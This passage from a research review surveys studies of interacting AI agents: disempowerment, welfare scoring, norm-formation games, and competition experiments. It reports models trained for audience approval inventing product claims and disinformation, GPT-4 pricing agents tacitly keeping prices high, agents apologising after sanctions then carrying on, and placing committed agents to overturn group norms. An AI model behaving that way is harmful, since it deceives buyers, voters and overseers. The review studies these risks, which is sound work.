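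Other critics point out that people will own the AI companies. Citizens who lost their wages could live on shares or on state benefits funded by taxing AI, and shareholders usually get companies to work for them. On this view, the likely danger is that a few people gain enormous power, since everybody would lose control only if AI systems were badly misaligned. Defenders of the argument reply that shares and benefits are only as safe as the state that protects them. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has no wages to fall back on. The disagreement matters less for democratic institutions than it first appears, because most citizens would lose their influence whether a few people kept control or nobody did.

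Another dispute is whether people would notice in time. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that slow damage should leave time to respond, whereas the warning of an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup might come too late. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. Their scenario has no strikes, protest parties or backlash, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

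This gap is serious because people respond to what they believe is happening as well as to what has happened. Jedlička compares the effect to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Public fear of AI could similarly produce restrictions long before most people had lost their jobs, though opposition does not always improve things. Jedlička concludes that the most serious disruptions may come from how societies react to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself.

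### How a welfare system could drift into social scoring

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) imagine a much more specific scenario, in which citizens' agents apply for welfare benefits and the government's agents assess the claims, make payments and look for fraud. Although nobody sets out to rank citizens, the agents produce an unofficial score that follows people from office to office and affects how each office treats them.

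Darius and colleagues knew of no welfare system that used interacting agents, so they drew on simpler automated systems. Their main case is SyRI, which the Dutch government used to look for welfare fraud, tax evasion and breaches of labour law. They also cite Robodebt, an Australian programme that sent automated debt demands to people who had received welfare. The table sets out the six steps and the evidence for each.

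| Step | What happens in the scenario | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An agent labels an applicant high-risk because of details such as her neighbourhood, which can stand in for ethnicity or income | Good, from simpler systems: SyRI used place of residence, household size and benefits |
| Spread | Other offices receive the label without the data behind it | Partial: SyRI's assessments could pass to other agencies |
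| Agreement | Other agents reach the same verdict, and each match looks like confirmation | Indirect: Dutch authorities often shared data and scoring methods, but nobody has seen welfare agents form a norm |
| Allocation | Offices concentrate their checks on people with the label | Partial: SyRI operated only in poor districts, but people chose those districts |
| Marginalisation | People with the label apply less often, and the system treats the drop as a fall in need | Mostly conjecture |
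| Loss of trust | Citizens avoid public offices, and their agents may stop cooperating | Good for people's distrust, none for agents that withdraw |

Interaction between agents matters most at the agreement step. In a hypothetical example, three offices each wrongly flag 5% of honest applicants. If their errors are independent, all three will flag the same honest person about once in 8,000 cases, so a triple match is strong evidence that an applicant is dishonest. If the offices use the same data and the same model, all three will flag an honest person once in 20 cases, and the second and third flags add no evidence. An official who doesn't know that the systems are related could easily mistake one error for three separate findings.

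The allocation step can then produce data that appear to justify the label. Suppose 5% of households in each of two districts break a benefit rule. Inspectors visit 400 households in the first district and 100 in the second, and find 20 breaches and 5 respectively. If next year's visits follow the number of breaches found, the first district will again get 80% of the visits, although its residents are no less honest. This part of the problem is fairly easy to detect if an analyst compares breaches per visit, because the rate is the same in both districts.

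Citizens' agents could make matters worse even while serving the people they represent well. An agent that learned to withhold unhelpful details might protect one applicant, but the government's agents could come to treat missing details as a sign of fraud. People who depend on public programmes would find it hardest to keep their data private. Darius and colleagues expect some human supervisors to remain, but think heavy workloads would push them to trust the automated verdicts.

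The evidence is strongest for the cascade's first step, in which one flawed system treats people unfairly, and its last, in which the public loses trust. It is much weaker for the steps between, which would turn an ordinary bad algorithm into a society-wide score. The real cases also ended differently from the scenario. SyRI faced organised resistance and a court case, and an Australian Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". These responses came only after many people had suffered, but they are the kind of opposition that Jedlička finds missing from gradual scenarios.

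### Failures without misbehaving agents

A system can fail even when each AI model in it does exactly what its developer intended. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop in which citizens make demands, institutions act on them, and the public learns the results and responds. They identify seven ways AI could break this loop. People who rely on similar models may frame issues in the same few ways, while personalised assistants may harden the views their users already hold. AI could produce more official submissions than staff can handle and more political content than anyone can check. It could also lead to decisions that nobody can audit, and governments may adopt a developer's values along with its software. Finally, citizens could lose their leverage, as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

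In one example, a public consultation has strict identity checks. Every letter comes from a real person, and none is false. Officials used to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knew and cared about the issue, but AI has made such letters easy to produce. The officials can therefore misjudge public opinion even though no submission breaks a rule.

Better alignment would not solve this problem, and it can add to others. Developers write rules for how their models should behave, and a government that buys a model gets those rules as defaults. In the boycott model's terms, the developer could become part of the classification institution without any legislature choosing it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that governments can adjust many defaults or run open-weight models. They expect the defaults to have the greatest effect where a government lacks the skills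 or authority to do so.

They write that all seven failures are already visible to some degree, but the evidence is uneven. For shared framing, they cite an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model moved towards its view. Their argument about citizens' leverage relies mostly on history and on trends in automation. Most of the seven failures can also arise without agents influencing one another, when many people use the same model or when institutions change their procedures to cope.

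These are all side effects, whereas a malicious AI swarm is a group of agents that someone coordinates to manipulate the public, for example by running thousands of fake accounts that seem to agree independently. In an early, simpler case of AI deception, robocalls in January 2024 used a synthetic version of Joe Biden's voice to urge an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters to save their vote for November. A swarm could hold a separate conversation with each voter, and agents that had first befriended people might be more persuasive, although nobody yet knows how persuasive. Because someone intends the result, investigators can look for signs of coordination and prosecutors can charge the organiser, but neither approach helps when thousands of honest people's agents happen to make the same choice.

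### The sceptical case

When generative AI was new, many commentators predicted that fake text and images would bring down democracies. The scholars who warn about agents acknowledge that, as of 2025, synthetic content had been more or less irrelevant compared with other threats to democratic institutions. Changing how people vote is difficult, and a tool that helps one party in one election is usually available to its rivals by the next. This record gives sceptics reason to doubt predictions that depend on persuasion. It is less relevant to agents that file appeals or choose suppliers, because they can have an effect without changing anyone's mind.

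Other sceptics accept that AI will be transformative but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the models' abilities. A ministry has to rewrite procedures, train staff and settle who is liable before it lets agents decide claims. This is a strong reply to gradual disempowerment and the social-scoring scenario, which both require institutions to hand over a great deal of work. But it is a weak reply to flooding, because people outside a ministry can start using agents at once, and a ministry that changes slowly stays exposed for longer.

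Institutions can also adapt, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give an encouraging example from Taiwan, where fake advertisements impersonating public figures had spread on social media. In 2024, the government asked 447 randomly chosen citizens, meeting online in 44 groups, to propose a response. A law followed with support from several parties, and such advertisements fell by 94% within a year. But victims could easily recognise this harm and name the platforms responsible, which would be harder with a slow loss of leverage over the state. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also argue that AI could shorten the time available for adaptation from decades to years while weakening the organisations that have to adapt.

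Better evidence could narrow these disagreements. The case for gradual disempowerment would be stronger if governments became less responsive to voters where AI replaced the most labour and revenue from wage taxes fell fastest, and weaker if voters there won new taxes on AI companies or a share of their profits. For the social-scoring scenario, researchers could follow people whose high-risk label turned out to be wrong. The cascade would look much more plausible if other offices kept treating these people as suspects after the correction, while the sceptics would have the better case if the correction spread as quickly as the label had.

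The pace of change is also measurable. Sceptics would be right about the pace if ministries that bought capable agents still relied on people for most decisions several years later. They would be wrong if agents took over most decisions within a year or two and officials rarely overruled them, particularly if audits kept finding mistakes the officials had missed.

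## Experiments on norms in groups of language models

The social-scoring scenario depends on agents in different offices reaching the same verdict. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether AI agents settle on shared patterns when they interact, and whether they will accept a loss to punish a wrongdoer, as buyers do in the boycott model. Nearly all of these experiments used language models from 2023 to early 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the exact figures are out of date, though some of the mechanisms may still apply.

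### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) used the naming game to study groups of agents. In this game, players try to settle on the same name for something without discussing it. A standard group had 24 agents, all running on the same language model. A program repeatedly drew two of them at random, and each chose a letter from the same list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed.

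Before each choice, an agent received a prompt containing the rules, an instruction to maximise its own points, and a record of its last five rounds. The prompt described a game between two players, and the researchers did not tell the agent that it belonged to a group. The agent therefore had a reason to match its current partner but no reason to bring about agreement among all 24 agents.

Two agents that choose at random from ten letters match one time in ten, so most early games failed. Then one letter became more common until it replaced the rest. Groups running on Meta's Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, or on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed on a single letter by about the fifteenth population round. In the team's later work, a population round has as many pairings as there are agents. If the same definition applies here, each agent had played about 30 games by then. Groups on Llama 2, the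 oldest of the four models, took longer. Llama 3 groups also reached agreement when they had 200 agents and when they could choose from all 26 letters.

### How unbiased agents produce a biased group

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, although every letter works equally well, and the favourites differed between models. Individual agents' preferences sometimes explain this. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A before they had any memory, and their groups always settled on A. But groups also showed collective bias, meaning that they favoured some letters even when their agents, tested alone, showed no preference.

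To find the source of the bias, the researchers limited the choice to two letters, Q and M, and recorded how a Llama 3.1 agent responded to each likely memory of earlier rounds. In the first round, the agent chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. In the second, it nearly always kept its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. Averaged over the four possible memories of the first round, it chose M 48.7% of the time, which again shows no clear bias.

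The bias appeared in the third round. The table shows the eight most likely memories in mirror-image pairs. If the agent treated the letters alike, the two percentages in each row would be equal.

| Memory of the first two rounds | Chance of choosing M | Chance of choosing Q if the letters are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Played M against Q, then Q against M | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Matched on Q, then played Q against M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
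| Played Q against M, then matched on M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Over all eight memories, the agent chose M 56.3% of the time. Nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50% comes from the top row, where the agent has failed to match twice. Such an agent has played each letter once and seen each letter once, so its record gives it no good reason to prefer either, but the model tends to choose M. A test of a single agent with no history can't reveal this tendency, because that agent has no failed matches in its memory.

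The bias then grows because agents that choose M slightly more often produce more matches on M, and agents stick with a letter that has matched. All 40 Llama 3.1 groups settled on M, as did all 40 Llama 3 groups and 36 of the 40 Llama 2 groups. The evidence of bias is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve.

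When agents adjust to one another, as in the naming game, a 56% lean toward one option can end in unanimity. In the earlier example of two suppliers, a 60% lean produced only 60% of the orders because the agents had no contact with one another.

### Larger groups, loaded words and networks

The team next replaced the letters, which have no social meaning, with words that do. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven word pairs, such as "her" and "his", on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese Qwen family. The team measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible memory, then simulated agents that followed those probabilities. This made it practical to study very large groups, and the simulations closely matched groups of live models.

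Interaction sometimes amplified or reversed a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created one where there was none. For example, single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay". When choosing between "her" and "his", single agents behaved much the same in all four models, but groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents leaned towards "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents leaned towards "his".

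Group size also affected which word the agents chose. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the group grew. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and pair of words, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. A developer who tested a few dozen agents could therefore conclude that the outcome was random, then release a larger system in which it was certain.

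In these groups, any agent could meet any other. Real agents usually deal with some partners much more than others, so Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated agents on networks, using the probabilities from the earlier study. Agreement usually took longer on networks with few links, up to twelve times as long. These networks also reversed which word won, but in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. For example, when any GPT-4o agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more. When each agent had only four contacts, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000.

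The same few researchers produced most of this work, and more replications by others would help. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) used live language models in groups of 16, with each agent connected to three neighbours. Passaro and colleagues cite it as evidence that agreement depends on how much agents remember. A larger gap is that each naming-game group ran on a single model, while Forter's figures suggest that real markets will mix at least three large products. These experiments don't show whether a mixed group would settle on the option its most common model favours, take longer to agree, or split.

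### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

A convention that arises by itself might be easy to replace. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this by adding committed agents, which always played the other letter, to groups that had long agreed on one letter. The critical mass is the share of committed agents needed to make the rest switch.

| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn M, the favoured letter | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
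|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A 2018 experiment on people, which Damon Centola led and Baronchelli co-wrote, found a critical mass of 25%. Estimates from theoretical models range from 10% to 40%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to the human figure, but the other models varied too widely for a single number to describe AI agents. At the highest threshold, 67%, the committed agents are a majority. At the other extreme, Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q abandoned it without any committed agents.

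The 2% figure represents one agent in a group of 48, the smallest number that the researchers could have added. They ran this test only three times, with agents that remembered three rounds instead of five. The result shows that one persistent dissenter could overturn a convention that the model did not favour, but it doesn't show what share of a large population would be needed. Passaro and colleagues found that a much smaller share could be enough in large groups of Llama 3.1 agents. In six of nine word pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 overturned the word that the groups did not favour.

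They also found that the committed agents' positions matter more than their number. On the most unequal network, a few agents had dozens of contacts while half had only four or five. The median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when the researchers placed them at random, and 35% when they held the worst-connected ones. An attacker could therefore change a norm by putting committed agents in well-connected positions, without hacking any agent or sending it false information. Networks of real agents can also be unequal, as on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

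The critical mass found in an experiment also depends partly on how long the experiment runs. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) used simple rule-following agents instead of language models and let the committed ones move around the network. In most settings, the old convention always fell if the simulation ran long enough. Flint Ashery and colleagues allowed 30 population rounds for three of their four models, and a smaller minority might have succeeded in 3,000.

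### Paying to punish

In the naming game, both players automatically lose 50 points for a mismatch, so neither has to decide whether punishing is worth the loss, as a buyer in the boycott model does. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, tested this kind of decision with agents running on GPT-4o. They wanted to simulate people, so they gave each agent a persona with a background and personality traits.

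Each agent watched a player keep all of the $10 he could have shared with someone else. The agent could then pay $2 to take $6 from him. The share of agents that punished the player was 64.8% when the researchers said a future partner would learn of the decision, and 48.9% when they said it would stay private.

Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-percentage-point difference to concern for reputation, and the punishment that remained in private to a moral motive. They offer this as a prediction about people but have not yet tested it. The 48.9% rate means little as a finding about AI agents because it depends on the personas the researchers wrote, and agents without personas punished every time. The drop in private is more informative because the researchers changed nothing else. It matters for shopping agents, whose refusals are usually private.

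The same team simulated a public-goods game, in which players choose how much of their own money to put into a common fund that grows and is then split equally among everyone. Each player does best by contributing nothing while others contribute. In some versions, agents could gossip about a player to that player's next partners. In others, they could also vote to exclude someone for a round, which is the closest thing in these experiments to a boycott. Among people, the power to exclude raises contributions more than gossip alone does. The simulated groups showed the same pattern when the researchers added a question asking each agent to think about its best strategy for long-term earnings. When the added question instead asked how the agent was feeling, groups contributed more with gossip alone.

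In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave their agents no goal and no hint about how to behave. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one. The table compares some of the results with those of an earlier experiment on people. A free rider here is an agent that contributes five tokens or fewer.

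| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | No comparable figure |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

People punished more often than they rewarded. Llama 3.3 agents contributed about as much as people did, but they gave about 17 rewards for every punishment. Their groups contained no free riders, so the agents might still punish one. Agents can therefore cooperate well in a test without showing that they would enforce the rules.

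The o1 models cooperated much less. They are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation. But as they increased the amount of reasoning in o3-mini, another reasoning model, its average contributions rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens.

Other experiments let strategies evolve. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes one by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve agents decided how much to give one another, and new agents learned from the advice of the most successful half. Over ten generations, giving rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. When agents could give up some of their own resources to punish others, Claude agents punished sparingly and did somewhat better, while agents on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash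 punished so much that they ended up with fewer resources. In another study the paper reviews, Horiguchi and colleagues instructed agents to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly every agent cheated, and agents that punished cheating were themselves punished for disrupting order. Willingness to punish can therefore protect a bad norm, as in Basu's example of caste.

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, had eight Llama 3 agents share restaurant bills. An agent could order a cheap meal or make the others help pay for an expensive one. Some agents had instructions to punish expensive orders, and after each meal an agent could switch to the strategy of one that was doing better. When the researchers let the model choose the size of the punishment, the strategy of ordering expensive meals until punished took over.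 When a punishment reduced its target's payoff by three or six times as much as the punisher's, strategies that cooperate and punish took over. This agrees with earlier mathematical models, but the evidence is weak because the team ran only six simulations, one for each setting, and a formula decided which agents changed strategy. The language model mostly had to follow the strategy in its prompt, which it did without error.

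### Rules that serve no purpose

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes an older experiment on how agents first learn to enforce rules. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with no knowledge and learns by trial and error from rewards. Gillian Hadfield, who helped devise the boycott model, was on the team.

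The agents moved around a grid and earned 4 points for each berry they ate. One of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous. Eating it had no effect for 100 steps, after which every further berry was worth only 1 point, so an agent could hardly tell which berry had harmed it. Agents could also fire a beam. The shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the rules banned a kind of berry, any agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour. An agent that then hit the offender with the beam received 35 points, a net gain of 15.

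Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, but a ban on it helped them do so. When the researchers also banned a harmless berry, which they called a silly rule, the agents learned to enforce and obey the rules faster. They ate less poison and were less likely to relapse into shooting innocent agents. The extra rule probably helped because it led to more offences early on, which gave the agents more practice at recognising and hitting offenders. However, each successful punishment took 20 points off the group's total, and that total was clearly higher with the extra rule only in the middle stages of training.

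Silly rules may also help members of a group learn whether the others still enforce rules at all. In a 2019 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, trivial rules gave members more chances to observe this. Polite forms of address in business letters might work this way between firms. If agents dropped such customs as pointless, people would lose an easy way to tell whether their partners still cared about the important rules.

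But the 2020 experiment leaves out the hardest part of the boycott model, where a buyer who boycotts a seller has to judge the offence and bear a loss. The researchers supplied the rules, marked every offender and rewarded agents for punishing. Köster and colleagues show that practice on trivial rules can make agents better at enforcement, but they don't test whether agents would enforce a rule when doing so leaves them worse off.

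### Which findings survive the criticism

Shymanski and colleagues call social simulation with language models "an emerging but still unreliable methodology", citing assessments that found the agents inconsistent and biased. One worry is that the models have read about these games, so a model that recognises the naming game might reproduce the ending it knows from a textbook. Barrie and Törnberg made this criticism of the naming-game study. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that agents have to adapt to the letters their partners play, and that committed agents could not overturn a convention if the model were reproducing a memorised ending. The favoured letters also differ between models.

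These are good answers to the objection that the models are repeating a known result. They are weaker against the possibility that a model recognises a coordination game and applies a strategy from its training data, such as copying the partner after a failure. That would be a serious problem for using the agents to learn about people, but a smaller one for predicting how AI agents behave, since agents in a real market will have been trained on the same kind of text.

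Sensitivity to prompts is a more serious problem, and it affects some results much more than others. Flint Ashery and colleagues rewrote their prompt as a story and as a bulleted list, and replaced the letters with random strings. Llama 3 groups still reached agreement and showed collective bias. Together with the later studies, this makes it fairly safe to say that groups of language models can form conventions, that these can differ from what single agents prefer, and that a committed minority can sometimes overturn them. But which word wins and how large the minority must be vary with the model, the words, the group's size and the network.

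The experiments on punishment have no comparable core finding. Giving agents personas cut the share that punished selfishness from 100% to about half or two-thirds, and adding one question reversed the effect of exclusion. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested 360 combinations of settings on one model family, Qwen 2.5. Untuned versions of a model contributed less at the start of a public-goods game than versions trained to follow instructions. Human contributions tend to fall from round to round as people become disillusioned with free riders, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. Simulated groups are therefore a poor guide to how human cooperation breaks down over time.

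A different kind of experiment does support one result about punishment. According to Anagnou and Salge, Bito et al. had models vote in a simulated meeting after hearing colleagues argue for the other side. Five of six models gave way more often when the social pressure was greater, for example when the ballot carried their name or the vote would count in a performance review. Agents therefore plausibly behave differently when others can see and judge what they do, though how much will depend on the model and the instructions.

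Anagnou and Salge object more fundamentally that the researchers gave the agents their motive to coordinate. The naming-game prompt sets rewards for matching and penalties for failing to match, and mathematicians already knew that such incentives produce conventions. In real use, a company might tell its purchasing agent to "get a good deal" while the agent's training inclines it to help the supplier too, and no prompt assigns points to either aim. The existing experiments show that agents can sustain a convention when given a reason to, but they reveal little about which norms agents would form from the inclinations they already have.

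### From letters to honesty

A convention about letters also creates different incentives from a norm of honesty. Once everyone plays M, an agent that switches to Q loses 50 points instead of gaining 100, so the convention enforces itself. But an agent gains most from lying when everyone else is truthful and trusting. The mill in the boycott model, for example, stays honest only if enough customers would refuse to buy from it after it cheated. Groups that easily agree on a letter may therefore fail to keep a norm of honesty, and the mixed results on punishment give little reason to expect that punishment would prevent this.

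Breaches of honesty are also harder to detect. Both players in the naming game learn immediately when their letters differ, but a buyer may never discover that a seller lied. Developers also train models to be honest, whereas an agent has no strong reason to prefer M to Q. That training might make honesty much harder for a committed minority to overturn than a naming convention, or it might fail when a principal's profits are at stake. The naming game can't show which would happen, because its players don't have to choose between right and wrong.

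What agents say about honesty can also mislead researchers. Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to do better, then carry on as before. An experiment on honesty would have to record how agents behave after a sanction and ignore what they write about it.

The naming game may be a better model of how agents interpret vague rules. Suppose many sellers' agents must decide whether "supports restful sleep" on a packet of tea counts as a health claim. Each has some reason to match the others, since a seller who is stricter than its rivals loses sales and one who is more lenient attracts complaints. The agents could settle on a shared interpretation that no regulator chose, and a slight bias in a language model they share could determine which one. They would then be doing part of the work of an institution that classifies such claims, even if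 they were all willing to obey the law.

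## Experiments with agents that compete for sales, votes and attention

A seller who tells the truth can lose customers to one who doesn't. AI agents may come under similar pressure, because companies will want agents that sell more and campaigns will want agents that win votes. Several experiments have tested whether competition leads agents to break rules that markets and elections depend on, without anyone telling them to.

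### Training models to please an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over an audience in three tasks, then checked how far the models' texts departed from the facts. A sales agent wrote a pitch for an electronic product from its Amazon description, a campaign agent wrote a short speech from a congressional candidate's biography, and an influencer agent wrote a social media post from a news article. Every prompt told the agent to stay faithful to its source. The agents ran on small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 that anyone can download.

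The customers, voters and social media users were simulated as well. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played 20 characters with short biographies. Training used 1,024 sources for each task and went as follows:

1. The model wrote two texts from the same source.
2. Each character read both, wrote down its thoughts and chose one.
3. The researchers trained the model to write more like the text that most characters preferred, and discarded the other.

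This method is called rejection fine-tuning. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the characters' written thoughts. The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new sources.

A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the sales pitches for claims that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under American consumer law. After training, for example, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. To detect disinformation, GPT-4o looked for numbers that were not in the source, such as a death toll of 80 in a post about a bombing when the source gave 78. This second check is crude because it counts added numbers that are true and misses false claims that contain no numbers.

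### What the percentages mean

El and Zou reported that a 6.3% rise in sales was accompanied by 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% rise in vote share by 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement by 188.6% more disinformation.

The two figures in each pair are on different scales. Every customer had to choose one of two pitches, so total sales could not rise, and two equally good models would each win half the time. A 6.3% rise in sales therefore means that the trained model won about 56.3% of its contests.

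The figures for harm give the increase as a percentage of the original rate. Most of the original rates were low, so a large percentage increase can mean few additional harmful texts.

| Fault | Model and training method | Before training | After training | Relative change | Extra texts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive marketing | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% | 3 |
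| Disinformation in elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% | 13 |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% | 33 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% | 31 |
| Encouraging harmful acts on social media | Qwen, text feedback | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% | 3 |

The pairs of figures also mix results from different models and methods. The 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama with text feedback, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 percentage points. Taking both figures from the same Llama model doesn't weaken the election result, since its disinformation rose by 26.2%.

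The sales result is much less reliable. GPT-4o checked the texts three times, and in two checks it flagged 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before and after training. The whole 14% rise came from the other check. The social media result for Qwen is much more reliable, because the rate of disinformation nearly tripled or more in all three checks. But competition for attention doesn't always increase disinformation. Llama's rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though it also became more popular with the audience.

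Even a small rise could matter at scale, since three extra deceptive pitches per 1,000 would mean 30,000 more among ten million. It matters more whether the rise would continue as companies kept training their models, and we can't tell that from one round of training.

### Simulated customers and real ones

One of the 20 characters was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and another was a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Using one model to play all the characters is a bigger problem than using fictional ones, because the trained agents may have learned what GPT-4o-mini responds to favorably. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with 20 characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

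The agents again became more popular. Deceptive marketing and populist language also increased again, by averages of 18.0% and 19.3% respectively. However, election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful acts fell slightly. Some of the original findings evidently depend on who the audience is.

The researchers also tested the sales pitches on people. In 925 choices, 38 participants picked the trained Llama model's pitch 520 times, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% rate among simulated customers. This shows that the model had become more persuasive to humans as well. Nearly all of its pitches passed the deception check, so the result doesn't show that dishonesty made them more persuasive. The participants also saw only the two pitches, so they couldn't detect an invented feature.

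A real buyer who notices that a watch case sold as silicone is plastic can return it, leave a bad review or avoid the seller in future. The simulated customers could do none of this, so the experiment tests competition without the refusals to deal that keep the mill honest in the boycott model. El and Zou acknowledge that people with outside knowledge might penalise fabrication, which would reduce the problem. They also point out that simulated customers may become more realistic, because a growing share of real customers could be AI agents that read the pitches on people's behalf.

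The researchers did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen texts, so they could not separate the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of further training itself. The results show that training for popularity can make a model less accurate, but not how much of the change is due to competition.

Some developers already restrict this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job, although it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

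### Sellers that avoid price wars

Competition can also fail when sellers stop undercutting each other. Two shops that sell similar goods each have a reason to charge less than the other, which benefits customers, but they earn more at the customers' expense if both keep prices high. Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, so it is harder to apply if their pricing software sets high prices without any agreement.

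In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents, each acting for one firm, set prices over 300 rounds. Each agent received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and their prompts did not indicate that the rival was an AI.

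Each item cost the firm 1 to supply. In a single round, if each firm chose its best price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92. The researchers compared two prompts, each in 21 runs. In both, they told the agent to maximise long-run profit. In the first, they also told it not to undermine profitability, while in the second they mentioned aggressive experiments and the extra sales that come from undercutting a competitor.

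The second prompt produced an average price of 1.69, about halfway from 1.47 to the monopoly price. The first produced higher prices, which sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first prompt on GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, and each firm earned about 22% more than it would have at the competitive price.

Agents with the first prompt wrote more often in their notes about avoiding a price war, which may help explain their prices. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, the researchers reset the simulation to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war and ran that round again. The agent then set a higher price. This is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does.

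Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, and it replied that it would not. Two merchants who each asked that question in good faith could use the same model and overcharge their customers without realizing it.

High prices are not inevitable. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again led to higher prices than the second, but the effect was weaker. About 76% of runs with the first prompt ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% of runs with the second, and the average price with the second prompt was below the competitive price. Garra also added a third seller that picked random prices around the competitive level. In all 14 of these runs, the two AI sellers ended up below the new competitive price. The third seller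 both added ordinary competition and disrupted the other two, so the result doesn't show which of these lowered prices. It suggests that findings from two sellers may not apply to a market with many.

Language models can also divide up markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes simulated firms that chose how much of several products to supply. The firms came to specialise in different products, so each faced less competition.

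### Cartels and broken promises

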